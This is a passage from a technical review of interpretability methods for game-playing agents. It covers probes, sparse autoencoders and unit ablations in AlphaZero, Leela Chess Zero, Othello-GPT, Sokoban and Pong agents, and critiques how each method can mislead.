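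McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. One of theirs is 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others are scores calculated by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, such as how freely the pieces can move (mobility). A linear probe estimates the concept c from all the units z of one layer:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

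For a yes-or-no concept, the sum then goes through the same squashing function as in Tesauro's backgammon units. The network itself stays fixed, and training adjusts only the probe's weights, to minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

The second part penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the units. For concepts with a numerical score, McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They measured accuracy with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

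Some concepts are easy to read from the board itself, so a good score means little without a comparison. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the network's input. If the probe does better on a hidden layer, the network has made the concept easier to read. As a second control, they trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that the layers don't make arbitrary labels for positions easy to fit.

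Neither control shows whether a single unit represents the concept. Suppose that the activations of 400 units are each 0.2 higher on average when the opponent threatens checkmate, and that each varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. If half the positions contain a threat, the best guess from any one unit is right 54% of the time. The sum of all 400 activations is 80 higher on average when there is a threat, and its random variation has a standard deviation of only 20. A probe that uses this sum is right 98% of the time, although none of the units is a concept neuron.

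The penalty on weights rules out the most extreme cases of this kind. McGrath and colleagues were struck by how well their probes did with only a small fraction of each layer's units, and inferred that channels specialise, but even 1% of a layer is 164 units.

The penalty can also make a specialised channel look worse than it is. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical channel that marks the opponent's queen whenever it can be captured. The queen might be on any square, so the information is spread over 64 units. A sparse probe may keep only the weights for squares where queens are often captured, and so score below 1 even though the channel marks every capturable queen.

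### What the probes found in AlphaZero

Probes could read many human concepts from the trained network, and a second training run gave very similar results. From 64,000 of the million training steps onwards, probes applied after ten layers predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75. Whether the opponent threatens checkmate became steadily easier to read from layer to layer. Several pawn-related concepts were hard to read anywhere.

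Some concepts, such as Stockfish's score for threats and the difference in the number of pieces, were easiest to read from an early layer and much harder to read from later ones. The network may use this information and then discard it, or later layers may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A search for concept neurons in only the last hidden layer, like the one in LunarLander, could therefore miss these concepts.

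McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In all 12 of these where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish deals with such exchanges by searching further ahead, so its score for the position doesn't have to include them. The probe had apparently picked up something related to Stockfish's score but different from it.

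McGrath and colleagues warn that, for any of their concepts, a layer may represent something that usually accompanies the human concept rather than the concept itself. The probe can't distinguish the two, and testing it on new positions doesn't help if they also occur together there.

Changing one concept on the board without changing another is often impossible. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers could instead alter the units that the probe relies on, but this may put the network into a state that no real position produces.

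### Concepts and the value estimate

A probe shows that a layer contains a concept, but the value output may ignore it. To study the value output, McGrath and colleagues predicted it from concepts calculated directly from the board:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here v̂ is the predicted value, and tanh maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1. They again used 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 for testing. When the only concepts were differences in the number of each piece, the weights approached the piece values taught to beginners after about 128,000 training steps. With six broader concepts from Stockfish, material (the value of the pieces on each side) began to predict the output at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to do so at about 32,000 steps, when many concepts also started to become readable from the hidden layers.

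This is evidence about what AlphaZero's value estimate tracks, but the calculation doesn't use the hidden units. The estimate could track king safety closely even if no single unit or direction represented it.

AlphaZero's layers feed both a value output and a policy output, so its concepts could come from learning to choose moves. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, studied the network in Stockfish 14.1, which only scores positions. They found that it detects threats such as forks, so a network can learn to do this without a policy output.

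The researchers also tried to explain the network's scores with a weighted sum of the 13 concepts in Stockfish's older, hand-written formula, but this explained less than half of the variation. All the concepts they probed for were easier to read from the first hidden layer than from the input, though the gain was tiny for "space", a measure of secure squares in the centre. The old formula's definition of king safety matched the network poorly. Yet in positions where the two disagreed, the network's evaluations of attacks on the king were more realistic, so it seems to have learned a better measure. A low probe score may therefore mean that the researchers chose the wrong definition of a concept.

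A high probe score is not a reliable guide to a concept's importance either. In a later study, *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) retrained Stockfish's network six times, each time leaving out every position with a particular concept. Each new network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions. Leaving out positions where only one side has a pair of bishops lowered the network's rating by 21.7 Elo points. Doing the same for a pair of knights lowered it by 10.0 points, although probes detected the two concepts almost equally well.

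Across the six concepts, the linear probes' accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the loss in rating. With so few concepts, two unrelated quantities would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about 13% of the time. The drop in accuracy when the concept was missing from the training data tracked the loss in rating more closely, with a correlation of 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for probes that were small neural networks.

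Probes also need someone to label the concept first, so they can't find concepts that people don't have. Pálsson and Björnsson cite Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts beyond human knowledge from a chess network and taught them to top grandmasters.

### What is known about AlphaZero's single units

McGrath and colleagues also used two methods that don't start from a list of concepts. The first reduced each layer's 256 channels to 36 factors, using the same matrix factorisation that Hilton and colleagues had used in CoinRun. Some factors were easy to interpret. One in layer 3 counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. Others show diagonal moves, but those in the first layer show only moves of up to three squares, because each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares.

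Most factors in AlphaZero's later layers remain unexplained. In CoinRun, each factor was nearly a single channel, but McGrath and colleagues report nothing similar for AlphaZero, where each factor may combine many channels.

The second method does examine single units. It measures how each unit's activity z varies with each input x, where x is 1 if a certain piece is on a certain square and 0 if not:

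cov(z, x) = average of zx − (average of z) × (average of x)

McGrath and colleagues calculated this covariance over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. They drew a board for each unit, on which pieces with higher covariance look more solid. The published examples are all units aligned with the square e4.

The first 15 channels of the first layer, an arbitrary selection, mostly respond to arrangements of pieces close to e4. Five hand-picked units seem to detect types of move. One responds to a bishop or a queen on f3, the two pieces that can move any distance diagonally. Another responds to a bishop or queen on d5 and also to a rook or queen on e3.

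Two channels were followed through all 20 layers. Each layer adds its own calculation to the previous layer's activity, so a channel can pass its information on unchanged. The tenth channel responds to the opponent's central pawns from the first layer to the last. The eighth responds first to an opposing bishop in the centre, then to an opposing pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3 that attacks e4, so a single label for it would be correct in only some of the layers.

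These units are concept neurons in the sense that their activity tracks something a chess player can name, but they track pieces and moves, which are close to the input. McGrath and colleagues didn't compare single units with mobility, king safety or any of the other concepts they had probed for. They describe concepts as distributed over a layer's units and leave open how single units relate to these distributed concepts.

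Covariance is also a poor measure of selectivity, because it makes common pieces look more important than they are. For an input that is 1 when a piece is present and 0 when it is absent, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference the piece makes to the unit's average activity, where p is the fraction of positions in which the piece is present. A piece that is present in 5% of positions and raises the average by 2.6 has a covariance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 2.6 ≈ 0.12. A piece present in half of all positions has about the same covariance if it raises the average by only 0.5.

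The diagrams can also include pieces that don't affect a unit but usually appear alongside pieces that do. The diagram for one first-layer unit shows rooks in two corners of the board, too far from e4 for the unit to receive any information about them. They appear because the pattern that excites the unit occurs mostly in openings, before the rooks have moved. McGrath and colleagues did not remove any of these units to see whether the value estimate or the moves changed.

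### Probes in Hex, Go and Othello

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used a stricter control for their probes in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. They studied an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain of pieces. The agent's network also has value and policy outputs. They probed every layer for nine patterns that Hex players learn, such as the bridge, in which two pieces have two possible links, so that if the opponent blocks one, the player can take the other.

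For the control, they moved every cell of the board to a random new place, using the same rearrangement for all boards. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but the patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. The probe's accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on shuffled ones shows how much the network's knowledge of Hex contributes. (Lovering and colleagues call this difference "selectivity", but it describes a probe and not how narrowly a unit responds.)

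Probes easily detected two patterns involving ladders, which are sequences of forced moves along an edge. But they did nearly as well on the shuffled control boards, perhaps because patterns at the edge have fewer possible arrangements. For most other patterns, probes did clearly better on real boards than on shuffled ones. Patterns that could win the game immediately were easiest to read from the final layers, and those that mattered only in the longer term were easiest to read from the middle layers.

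Lovering and colleagues also built boards where the agent could win only by using a pattern correctly. By the end of training it could use all the patterns that help to connect pieces, but its play on these boards began to improve before the patterns became easier to read from the network, apparently because the search through future moves found them first. So an agent's moves can be consistent with a concept before its network represents it. They did not test whether the network's failure to represent a pattern on a given board makes the agent misplay it.

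Researchers can also take concepts from what people write about games. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 10,000 Go games with written comments. They trained probes to predict from the hidden layers whether a comment would mention a term such as "ko" or "atari". The probes worked for two policy networks, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, and worked best in the later layers.

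Othello-GPT is a language model trained on lists of Othello moves only to predict legal moves. It has no value output and is not trained to play well. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether its hidden layers still contain the state of the board. Guessing that every square is empty would be right 52.95% of the time, so a probe has to do better than that.

Early linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" failed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that Nanda and colleagues later changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. They trained one linear probe for each of the 64 squares and could then read the board almost perfectly.

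The labels matter because a linear probe can only apply a cut-off to a weighted sum. Suppose the value along some direction is +1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and a white disc does the opposite. No cut-off on this value separates black discs from white ones, although the network has the information to tell them apart.

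Researchers also changed Othello-GPT's activity so that a probe would read a different disc on one square, while leaving the list of moves it was given unchanged. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that if the predicted moves change to fit the altered board, this is strong evidence that the network uses the information the probe reads. Such a test can provide evidence that a direction in the network's activity influences its predictions, but it does not test any single unit.

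### Why one unit may serve several concepts

The AlphaZero unit that responds to a diagonal mover on d5 and a straight mover on e3 is polysemantic. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes the leading explanation, superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction, so concepts have to share units.

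Four units, for example, can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair. A pin might activate units 1 and 2, a fork units 1 and 3, and so on. Unit 1 is then active for every pin but also for two other concepts, so if the concepts are equally common and only one occurs at a time, its Jaccard similarity with "pin" is only 1/3. A linear probe can still detect pins perfectly by adding the activations of units 1 and 2, because the total is 2 for a pin and at most 1 for anything else.

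When concepts share units, the active units can be ambiguous if several concepts occur together. If one concept activates units 1 and 2 and another activates units 3 and 4, all four units are active when both occur. The same four would be active for two other concepts, one using units 1 and 3 and the other using units 2 and 4. Sharing units therefore works best for rare concepts, which seldom occur together. Many chess tactics are rare, so we might expect them to share units.

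### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts without any labels. It is a small network that turns a layer's activity x into a longer list of features h, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from that list. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), a study of Othello-GPT, gives the quantity that its training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error between the activity and its reconstruction x̂. The second is λ times the sum of the sizes of all the features, which penalises using many features at once.

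In the four-unit example, the autoencoder could have one feature for each unit or one for each pair. Suppose that every feature at strength 1 contributes a vector of length 1 to the reconstruction. Rebuilding a pin then takes two single-unit features at strength 1, for a total of 2, or one pair feature at strength √2 ≈ 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the pair feature, which matches the concept. *Position* (2025) calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so researchers still have to work out what each feature means.

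Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between single units and learned features in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They studied BT4, a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by self-play like AlphaZero. BT4 also estimates the value of a position, but they analyzed how it chooses moves. They used transcoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the output of a block of hidden units from its input. Each transcoder has 16,384 features and keeps only the 30 most active for each square.

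Three chess players then rated, in a blind comparison, how consistent the activity of single units and transcoder features was on a scale from 1 to 5. Single units averaged 2.05 and transcoder features 4.15. This is the best evidence so far that single units are a poor place to look for concepts in a strong chess network, though it comes from only three raters and one network. Some units could still be easy to interpret, since 2.05 is an average.

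Lin and colleagues checked selected features against rules about the position and reported precision and recall. The last column below gives the Jaccard similarity, calculated here from those two figures.

| Feature | Precision | Recall | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% | 0.84 |
| Value estimate below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% | 0.67 |
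| Queen exchange | 74.6% | 49.5% | 0.42 |
| Value estimate above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% | 0.40 |
| Opponent's queen threatens checkmate in one move | 67.0% | 10.0% | 0.10 |

The match is perfect for the knight, which is already part of the input, and much weaker for the checkmate threat. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall of some features mainly to splitting, where several narrower features each cover part of one human concept. A sparse autoencoder can therefore spread one concept across many features, which is the reverse of the original problem of one unit responding to many concepts.

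The two value features are the closest thing here to a detector for winning or losing. But they are in the last layer and match the network's own estimate, so they show that the layer contains that estimate, not how the network computes it.

The transcoders are also only approximations. Lin and colleagues report that all their replacement modules, including a similar one for the parts of the network that move information between squares, explain more than 60% of the variance in the original output. The features may therefore leave out a substantial share of the activity in the worst layers.

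Choosing which features to show can also make a network look more interpretable than it is. *Chessformer* (2026) reduces this problem for Maia-3, a network that predicts human players' moves, by labeling the first 20 features from each layer of a transcoder with 8,192 features. The order of the features is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample. *Chessformer* describes the features as highly interpretable, but its labels, like the submarine label in Seaquest, come from the positions that activate each feature most.

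Sparse autoencoders have also found features related to actions. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) looks for concepts related to planning in Leela Chess Zero. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies the policy of an agent that must work out from feedback which shapes belong in which buckets, and finds that some features correspond to particular actions under a particular rule.

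Lin and colleagues also tested whether features affect BT4's moves. In one position, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2 raised the probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn there but setting the "own pawn" feature on that square to zero raised it to 90.6%, so for this decision, that single feature on g2 seems to account for almost all of the pawn's effect.

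Other information about the same position was more spread out across layers. The checkmate works because White's bishop on d3 also attacks h7, the square the queen moves to, and Lin and colleagues found three features in different layers that pass this information on. When they cut the link from d3 to h7 in all three, the probability of the checkmating move fell only from 28.75% to 23.35%. They attribute this to similar features in other layers, so even a correctly labelled feature may be only one of several with the same function.

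## Removing units to see whether the agent needs them

The most direct way to find out whether an agent needs a unit is to remove the unit and watch the agent play. Few researchers have done this for single units in game-playing agents. The most informative case is a Pong agent with only three active units in its first fully connected layer. Removing one of them cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4, but what that unit detects is still unclear.

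### What an ablation can show

*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary. If an agent dodges enemies but runs into them once a unit is removed, that unit was necessary for dodging. To test whether the unit is sufficient, one can remove every other unit in the layer and check whether the agent still dodges. Both tests keep the observation fixed, whereas changing the observation, such as the hand in Blackjack, can change every unit's activation at once.

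If removing a unit has no effect, the network may have a backup. Suppose two units each have an activity of 1 when an enemy is near, and the next layer caps their sum at 1. Removing one unit leaves the sum at 1, so the agent can still detect the enemy unless both are removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found a more active kind of backup in language models, where removing one attention layer increased the effect of another.

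If removing a unit has an effect, the cause may be the value that replaced its activity. Suppose a unit's activity always lies between 95 and 105, with an average of 100. Only the variation carries information about the screen, but setting the unit to zero also removes a constant of about 100 that was present throughout training. Later layers then receive inputs that never occurred in training, and the agent may fail for that reason alone. Setting the unit to 100 would remove only the information.

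Replacing a unit's activation with its average isn't always safer than setting it to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing channels of an image classifier at their averages did more damage than zeroing them, possibly because many channels are often silent, so zero is a normal value for them and the average is not. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each replacement as a dose, since zero and the average change a component by different amounts. If both replacements affect play in the same way, the result is easier to trust.

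Ablating a unit in a trained network also cannot show whether a network that had never formed the unit would have found another solution and done just as well. As Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, the rest of the trained network learned its weights with the unit present.

### Whether easily interpreted units matter more

It would be convenient if the units that people can name were also the ones the network relies on. Morcos and colleagues tested something close to this in image classifiers. They scored each unit by comparing its average activity for its favourite class, μ_max, with its average for all other classes, μ_other:

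selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

A unit whose activation averages 4 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. The researchers then removed each unit and measured how much the classifier's error rose. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the rise in error. In a network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to raise the error less, though nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers.

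These results are about selectivity for classes, which are not the same as concepts. A unit that detects snow would respond to ski resorts, glaciers and mountains, so it could score low on class selectivity even though the concept it detects is easy to name. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure selectivity for features.

Total error can also hide what a unit does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found units that matter a great deal for particular classes but little for overall accuracy. Similarly, the CoinRun weight edits mainly increased deaths from the matching hazard. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos list studies of single-unit removal that reach opposite conclusions about selective units, and suggest that the method itself may explain the disagreement.

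An early ablation study of reinforcement learning agents does not settle whether agents need particular units either. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained an actor-critic agent on each of three control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and swinging up a pole on a cart and then balancing it. They removed units only from the actor, which was a separate network from the critic, so the study does not show how ablation affects value estimates. They removed units in blocks of neighbours, from 5% to 90% of a layer, and never singly. The order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so each block is in effect a random sample.

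The agents were often surprisingly robust to losing units. In the balancing task, removing up to half of the first layer generally did no harm, and in the pendulum task some removals raised the score. But in the task that combined swinging and balancing, removing units 100 to 119 of the 400 in the first layer made the agent fail, while removing most other blocks of that size made little difference.

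Meyes and colleagues measured how strongly each unit's activity correlated with the agent's actions after a removal. In the two cart tasks, the agents that scored well tended to have weak or moderate correlations, while in the pendulum task stronger correlations went with higher scores. But an agent that has dropped its pole behaves differently from one that is balancing it, so the changed correlations may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Meyes and colleagues did not test whether easily interpreted units mattered more, and cite Morcos and colleagues for the finding that such units don't.

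### Pong agents with a handful of active units

Norton's *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) studied networks with so few active units that removing a single one should be informative. The networks have the same three convolutional layers as the 2015 Atari network, which turn each observation into 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 numbers. Norton gave these layers random weights and never trained them. He used PPO, an actor-critic method, to train only the two fully connected layers of 64 units that follow, and the policy and value outputs that share them.

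A unit counted as active if its average activity was above 0.01. The paper reports as its main result that these agents solved deterministic Pong with 1 to 3 active units in the first fully connected layer, while agents with trained convolutional layers used 58 to 64. The appendix gives different numbers. The five agents trained on deterministic Pong had 3, 4, 6, 8 and 8 active units, and finished with scores between +16.3 and +20.1, where +21 is a perfect game. The agents with one or two active units used different software and played a version of the game that sometimes repeats the previous action. They scored between −11.5 and −0.9, so they had not solved Pong.

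Norton first took the number of active units as a measure of a game's complexity, because Breakout agents had about 20 and Space Invaders agents had 42. Norton (2026) withdrew that conclusion in November, in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*. Most of a Pong screen is bright and never changes, so the encoder's 3,136 outputs are nearly the same for every frame. A unit with random weights therefore tends to be always on or always off. If it is always off, training can't change its weights, so it stays off.

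Subtracting the average screen from each observation removes most of this constant part. With the same game and the same random layers, the number of live units (those on in at least 1% of frames) rose from 3–6 to 59–63. The agents also learned much faster. So the three active units of the best-studied agent do not show that Pong requires three concepts.

### Removing every active unit at once

The main ablation in the July paper sets all the active units of the layer to zero. The table gives the average score for some of the agents before and after the ablation.

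| Game | Convolutional layers | Active units | Intact score | Score without active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Random | 5 | +14.1 | −21.0 |
| Pong | Random | 11 | +18.7 | −21.0 |
| Pong | Trained | 64 | +20.6 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | Random | 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Freeway | Random | 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Freeway | Random | 2 | 21.2 | 0.0 |

In Pong, −21 is the worst possible score, and Norton concluded that the active units carry all the information the agent needs. But removing the active units is almost guaranteed to make the score collapse. In the trained network all 64 units are active, so the ablation deletes the whole layer. Everything after it then receives the same input on every frame, and the agent's actions no longer depend on the screen. In the other networks, the remaining units hardly respond to anything, so the result is nearly the same. The reverse test, removing only the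 inactive units, is almost as certain to leave play unchanged.

The July paper also reports that this collapse was already present after 5 million training steps, long before the agents could play. By then, two of the three agents tracked scored −21 with all their units in place and the third scored −18.6, so removing units could hardly have lowered their scores.

In Freeway, a collapse in score after removing units does not even prove that the units carried information about the screen. An agent that always presses "up" scores about 21 or 22, and one agent scored 21.1 with no active units. The agents with five and two active units scored about the same, but fell to zero when those units were removed. Norton took this as confirmation that the units carry information. They might instead be on in every frame and push the agent towards "up", in which case removing them would leave it stuck on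 some other action. Replacing each unit's activation with its average would distinguish the two explanations.

In November, Norton set pass levels for this kind of test in advance. The results met those levels in the first Breakout experiments, barely met them in Space Invaders, and missed them in three other experiments. Norton did not run the test on the new Pong agents with 59 to 63 live units.

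### The three units, and unit 54 in particular

Removing one unit at a time is more informative, and the July paper reports one such result. The agent has three active units, numbered 42, 47 and 54. For each unit, Norton calculated its correlation with the value estimate and its Fisher ratio, which compares how much the unit's average activity differs between actions to how much its activity varies within each action.

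| Unit | Fisher ratio | Correlation with value | Share of value's variance explained | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 | 26.4% | Not reported |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 | 7.7% | Not reported |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 | 26.7% | +7.4 |

Norton describes units 42 and 47 as mainly supporting the choice of action and unit 54 as a "value encoder". Unit 54 stands out for its low Fisher ratio, but its correlation with value is almost identical to unit 42's. A correlation of 0.516 also leaves nearly three quarters of the variation in the value estimate unexplained.

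A small neural network could predict the value estimate from all three units with an R² of 0.993. The agent's own value output receives almost no input except these three units, so any sufficiently flexible model should be able to recover the estimate from them, whatever they detect.

Calling unit 54 a value encoder also doesn't explain why removing it lowered the score by 12 points. The value output doesn't choose moves, so the policy must depend on the unit too.

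A low Fisher ratio is compatible with this. Suppose one unit gives the height of the ball and another the height of the paddle, both from 0 to 100, and the agent moves up whenever the ball is higher. If the paddle follows the ball closely all over the screen, its average height will be about 50 whether the agent is moving up or down, so the paddle unit will have a Fisher ratio near zero. But setting that unit to zero would make the ball seem higher than the paddle nearly all the time, and the agent would keep moving up. Unit 54 could be like this paddle unit, and so an object detector after all.

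Unit 54 could also be on in every frame, like the unit with an activity between 95 and 105. The average activities for "up" and "down" are 127 apart across the three units, so their activities are large, and setting one to zero may be a drastic change. The July paper doesn't give unit 54's average activity or the effect of fixing the unit at that average.

Only three units in the layer are active, so few others could compensate for a missing one, which makes this a good network for removing one unit at a time. Removing units 42 and 47 separately would show whether a loss of 12 points is large or typical. Comparing each unit's activity with the positions of the ball and paddles would also help. In November, Norton found that a weighted sum of the 3,136 random features could predict these positions with an R² of at least 0.83, so the information was available to the units.

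### Telling a value tracker from an object detector

Unit 54 raises a problem for every method of finding concept neurons. A unit that tracks expected reward will correlate with any object that predicts reward, so it can be mistaken for a concept neuron even if it doesn't detect any object.

In a hypothetical submarine game, the value estimate is usually 10 but drops to 4 when the agent is in danger, and one hidden unit switches on whenever the estimate is low. Of 1,000 recorded frames, 100 have a low value, 90 because an enemy is close and 10 because oxygen is running out. Another 5 frames show an enemy that can't reach the agent. The unit is on in 100 frames and an enemy is present in 95. Both are true in 90 frames and at least one is true in 105, so the Jaccard similarity is 90/105 = 0.86. Most researchers would call this an enemy neuron. The frames that activate it most would nearly all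 show enemies, and removing it might well make the agent collide with them.

To separate the two, we need frames where the object and the value come apart:

| Frame | Value estimate | Enemy detector | Low-value tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy close | 4 | On | On |
| Enemy that can't reach the agent | 10 | On | Off |
| No enemy, oxygen low | 4 | Off | On |
| No enemy, oxygen full | 10 | Off | Off |

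Only the two middle rows of the table distinguish the units, and the situations in those rows are rare in ordinary play. The table should use the network's own value estimate, not the reward the agent later collected, because a unit may follow the estimate even when the estimate is wrong.

Picking recorded frames with equal values can itself create a misleading correlation between objects. Suppose a coin adds 2 to the value and an enemy subtracts 2. Among frames with a value of exactly 10, an enemy is present only if a coin offsets it, so a coin detector would look like a perfect enemy detector. It is safer to build the frames, for example by editing the game's memory, so that the enemy appears both with and without the coin.

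The categories can also overlap. An enemy detector that strongly lowers the value estimate will correlate with that estimate because it helps to produce it, so a correlation with value is not evidence that a unit isn't an object detector. The test is whether the unit still responds to the object when the value stays the same.

Some methods for selecting units favor those that track value. *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies "skill neurons" by how reliably activity above or below a unit's usual level coincides with the agent doing well. This may be a sensible way to choose which units to protect during further training, which is the paper's purpose. But a unit that simply tracked expected reward would rank near the top, so a high rank doesn't show that a unit detects anything in particular.

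*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately looks for value neurons in language models, and its ablation has better controls. It sets the top 1% of value neurons in a layer to zero and compares the loss of accuracy on maths problems with the loss from removing other groups of the same size. One group is random, and another contains the units most useful for predicting the next word. A similar test in Pong would compare the effect of removing unit 54 with that of removing other units with equally large activities.

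### Removals in Sokoban, Sudoku and Othello

The nearest recent equivalent in a game-playing agent is an experiment that removes groups of channels. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a Sokoban-playing actor-critic agent whose network has a memory. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and labelled 59 as path channels. High activity at a square in one of these channels means that a box or the agent will later leave that square in a particular direction.

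Removing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and removing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Path channels matter more even when the same number are removed, since removing 37 of them at random cut the share by 41.3%.

Their method also keeps activities closer to normal than setting units to zero does. They erased only what a channel had stored from the previous step, then let the network recompute its activity from the current screen. The test therefore measures how much the agent needs a channel's memory rather than the channel as a whole. The other 37 channels include those that represent the agent's next move. When Taufeeque and colleagues rewrote the activities of those channels, they could make the agent take a different action about 99% of the time. The agent relies on these channels, even though erasing the group's memory did little harm.

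Rewriting the channels that show where boxes will go also worked, in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 82.5% for directions found by linear probes. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the agent estimates value by counting the active squares in the path channels, since it loses 0.1 points with every step, but they didn't test this. If they are right, each of these units contributes to the value estimate while representing a single planned move, a much clearer role than anyone has established for unit 54.

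Two studies of networks trained without rewards used tests that could be adapted to game agents. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a Sudoku network on boards where two cells each have only one possible digit. Fixing the unit or units for one cell at their average value lowered the probability of that cell's digit by 0.59 and barely affected the network's score for the other cell's digit. The second cell is a control on the same board, so general damage to the network can't explain the result. An equivalent test of an enemy unit would use a frame with both an enemy and a pit. With the unit fixed, the agent should stop reacting to the enemy but still avoid the pit.

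*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the description of a unit is accurate as well as whether the unit matters. It replaces units with decision trees, which predict each unit's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the game. The network still predicted legal moves accurately with the trees, but did much worse when the same units were removed or fixed at their averages. The LunarLander unit for two legs on the ground could be tested the same way, by setting its activity to 7.9 when both legs are down and zero otherwise, then checking whether the agent still lands as well.

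## How far the findings hold in other levels, games and networks

Most of the units described so far come from a single trained network playing the game it learned. In CoinRun, features with sensible roles became common only in agents that had trained on thousands of different levels. In a maze game, an agent with channels that track a piece of cheese still often fails to go to it. Researchers have rarely trained a game-playing network a second time to see whether the same unit appears again.

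### New levels and the diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues had the most success interpreting a CoinRun layer that detects objects, whose arrangement changes from one game level to the next. Their more general diversity hypothesis is that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as colours, objects or the rules of a game, if and only if its training varies enough at that level.

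The "only if" half is about memorisation. An agent that keeps seeing the same 100 levels can learn that a certain piece of background means "40 steps to go", so it has little need to recognise buzzsaws in general. With 100,000 levels, memorising is much harder and recognising buzzsaws is more useful. Hilton and colleagues expect the "if" half to hold very often but not always, because a feature must matter to the task as well as vary.

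To test the idea, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. They extracted eight features from each agent, and two researchers separately scored how interpretable the features were without seeing how many levels the agent had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same objects and its effect on the value estimate made sense. For each number of levels, the table gives the average and range of the four scores and the two agents' average success on unseen levels.

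| Training levels | Interpretable features | Range of the four scores | Success on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4–53% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 6–23% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 10–21% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 24–45% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 54–90% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 75–90% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 70–96% | 99% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so the agents with few interpretable features had not simply failed to learn.

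The interpretability scores are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%, and without the higher score the average for agents trained on 100 levels would be 9%. But the lowest score at 10,000 levels is above the highest score at any smaller number of levels, which is hard to attribute to noise. Interpretability does not always rise with success on unseen levels. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success improved by 11 percentage points while interpretability did not improve.

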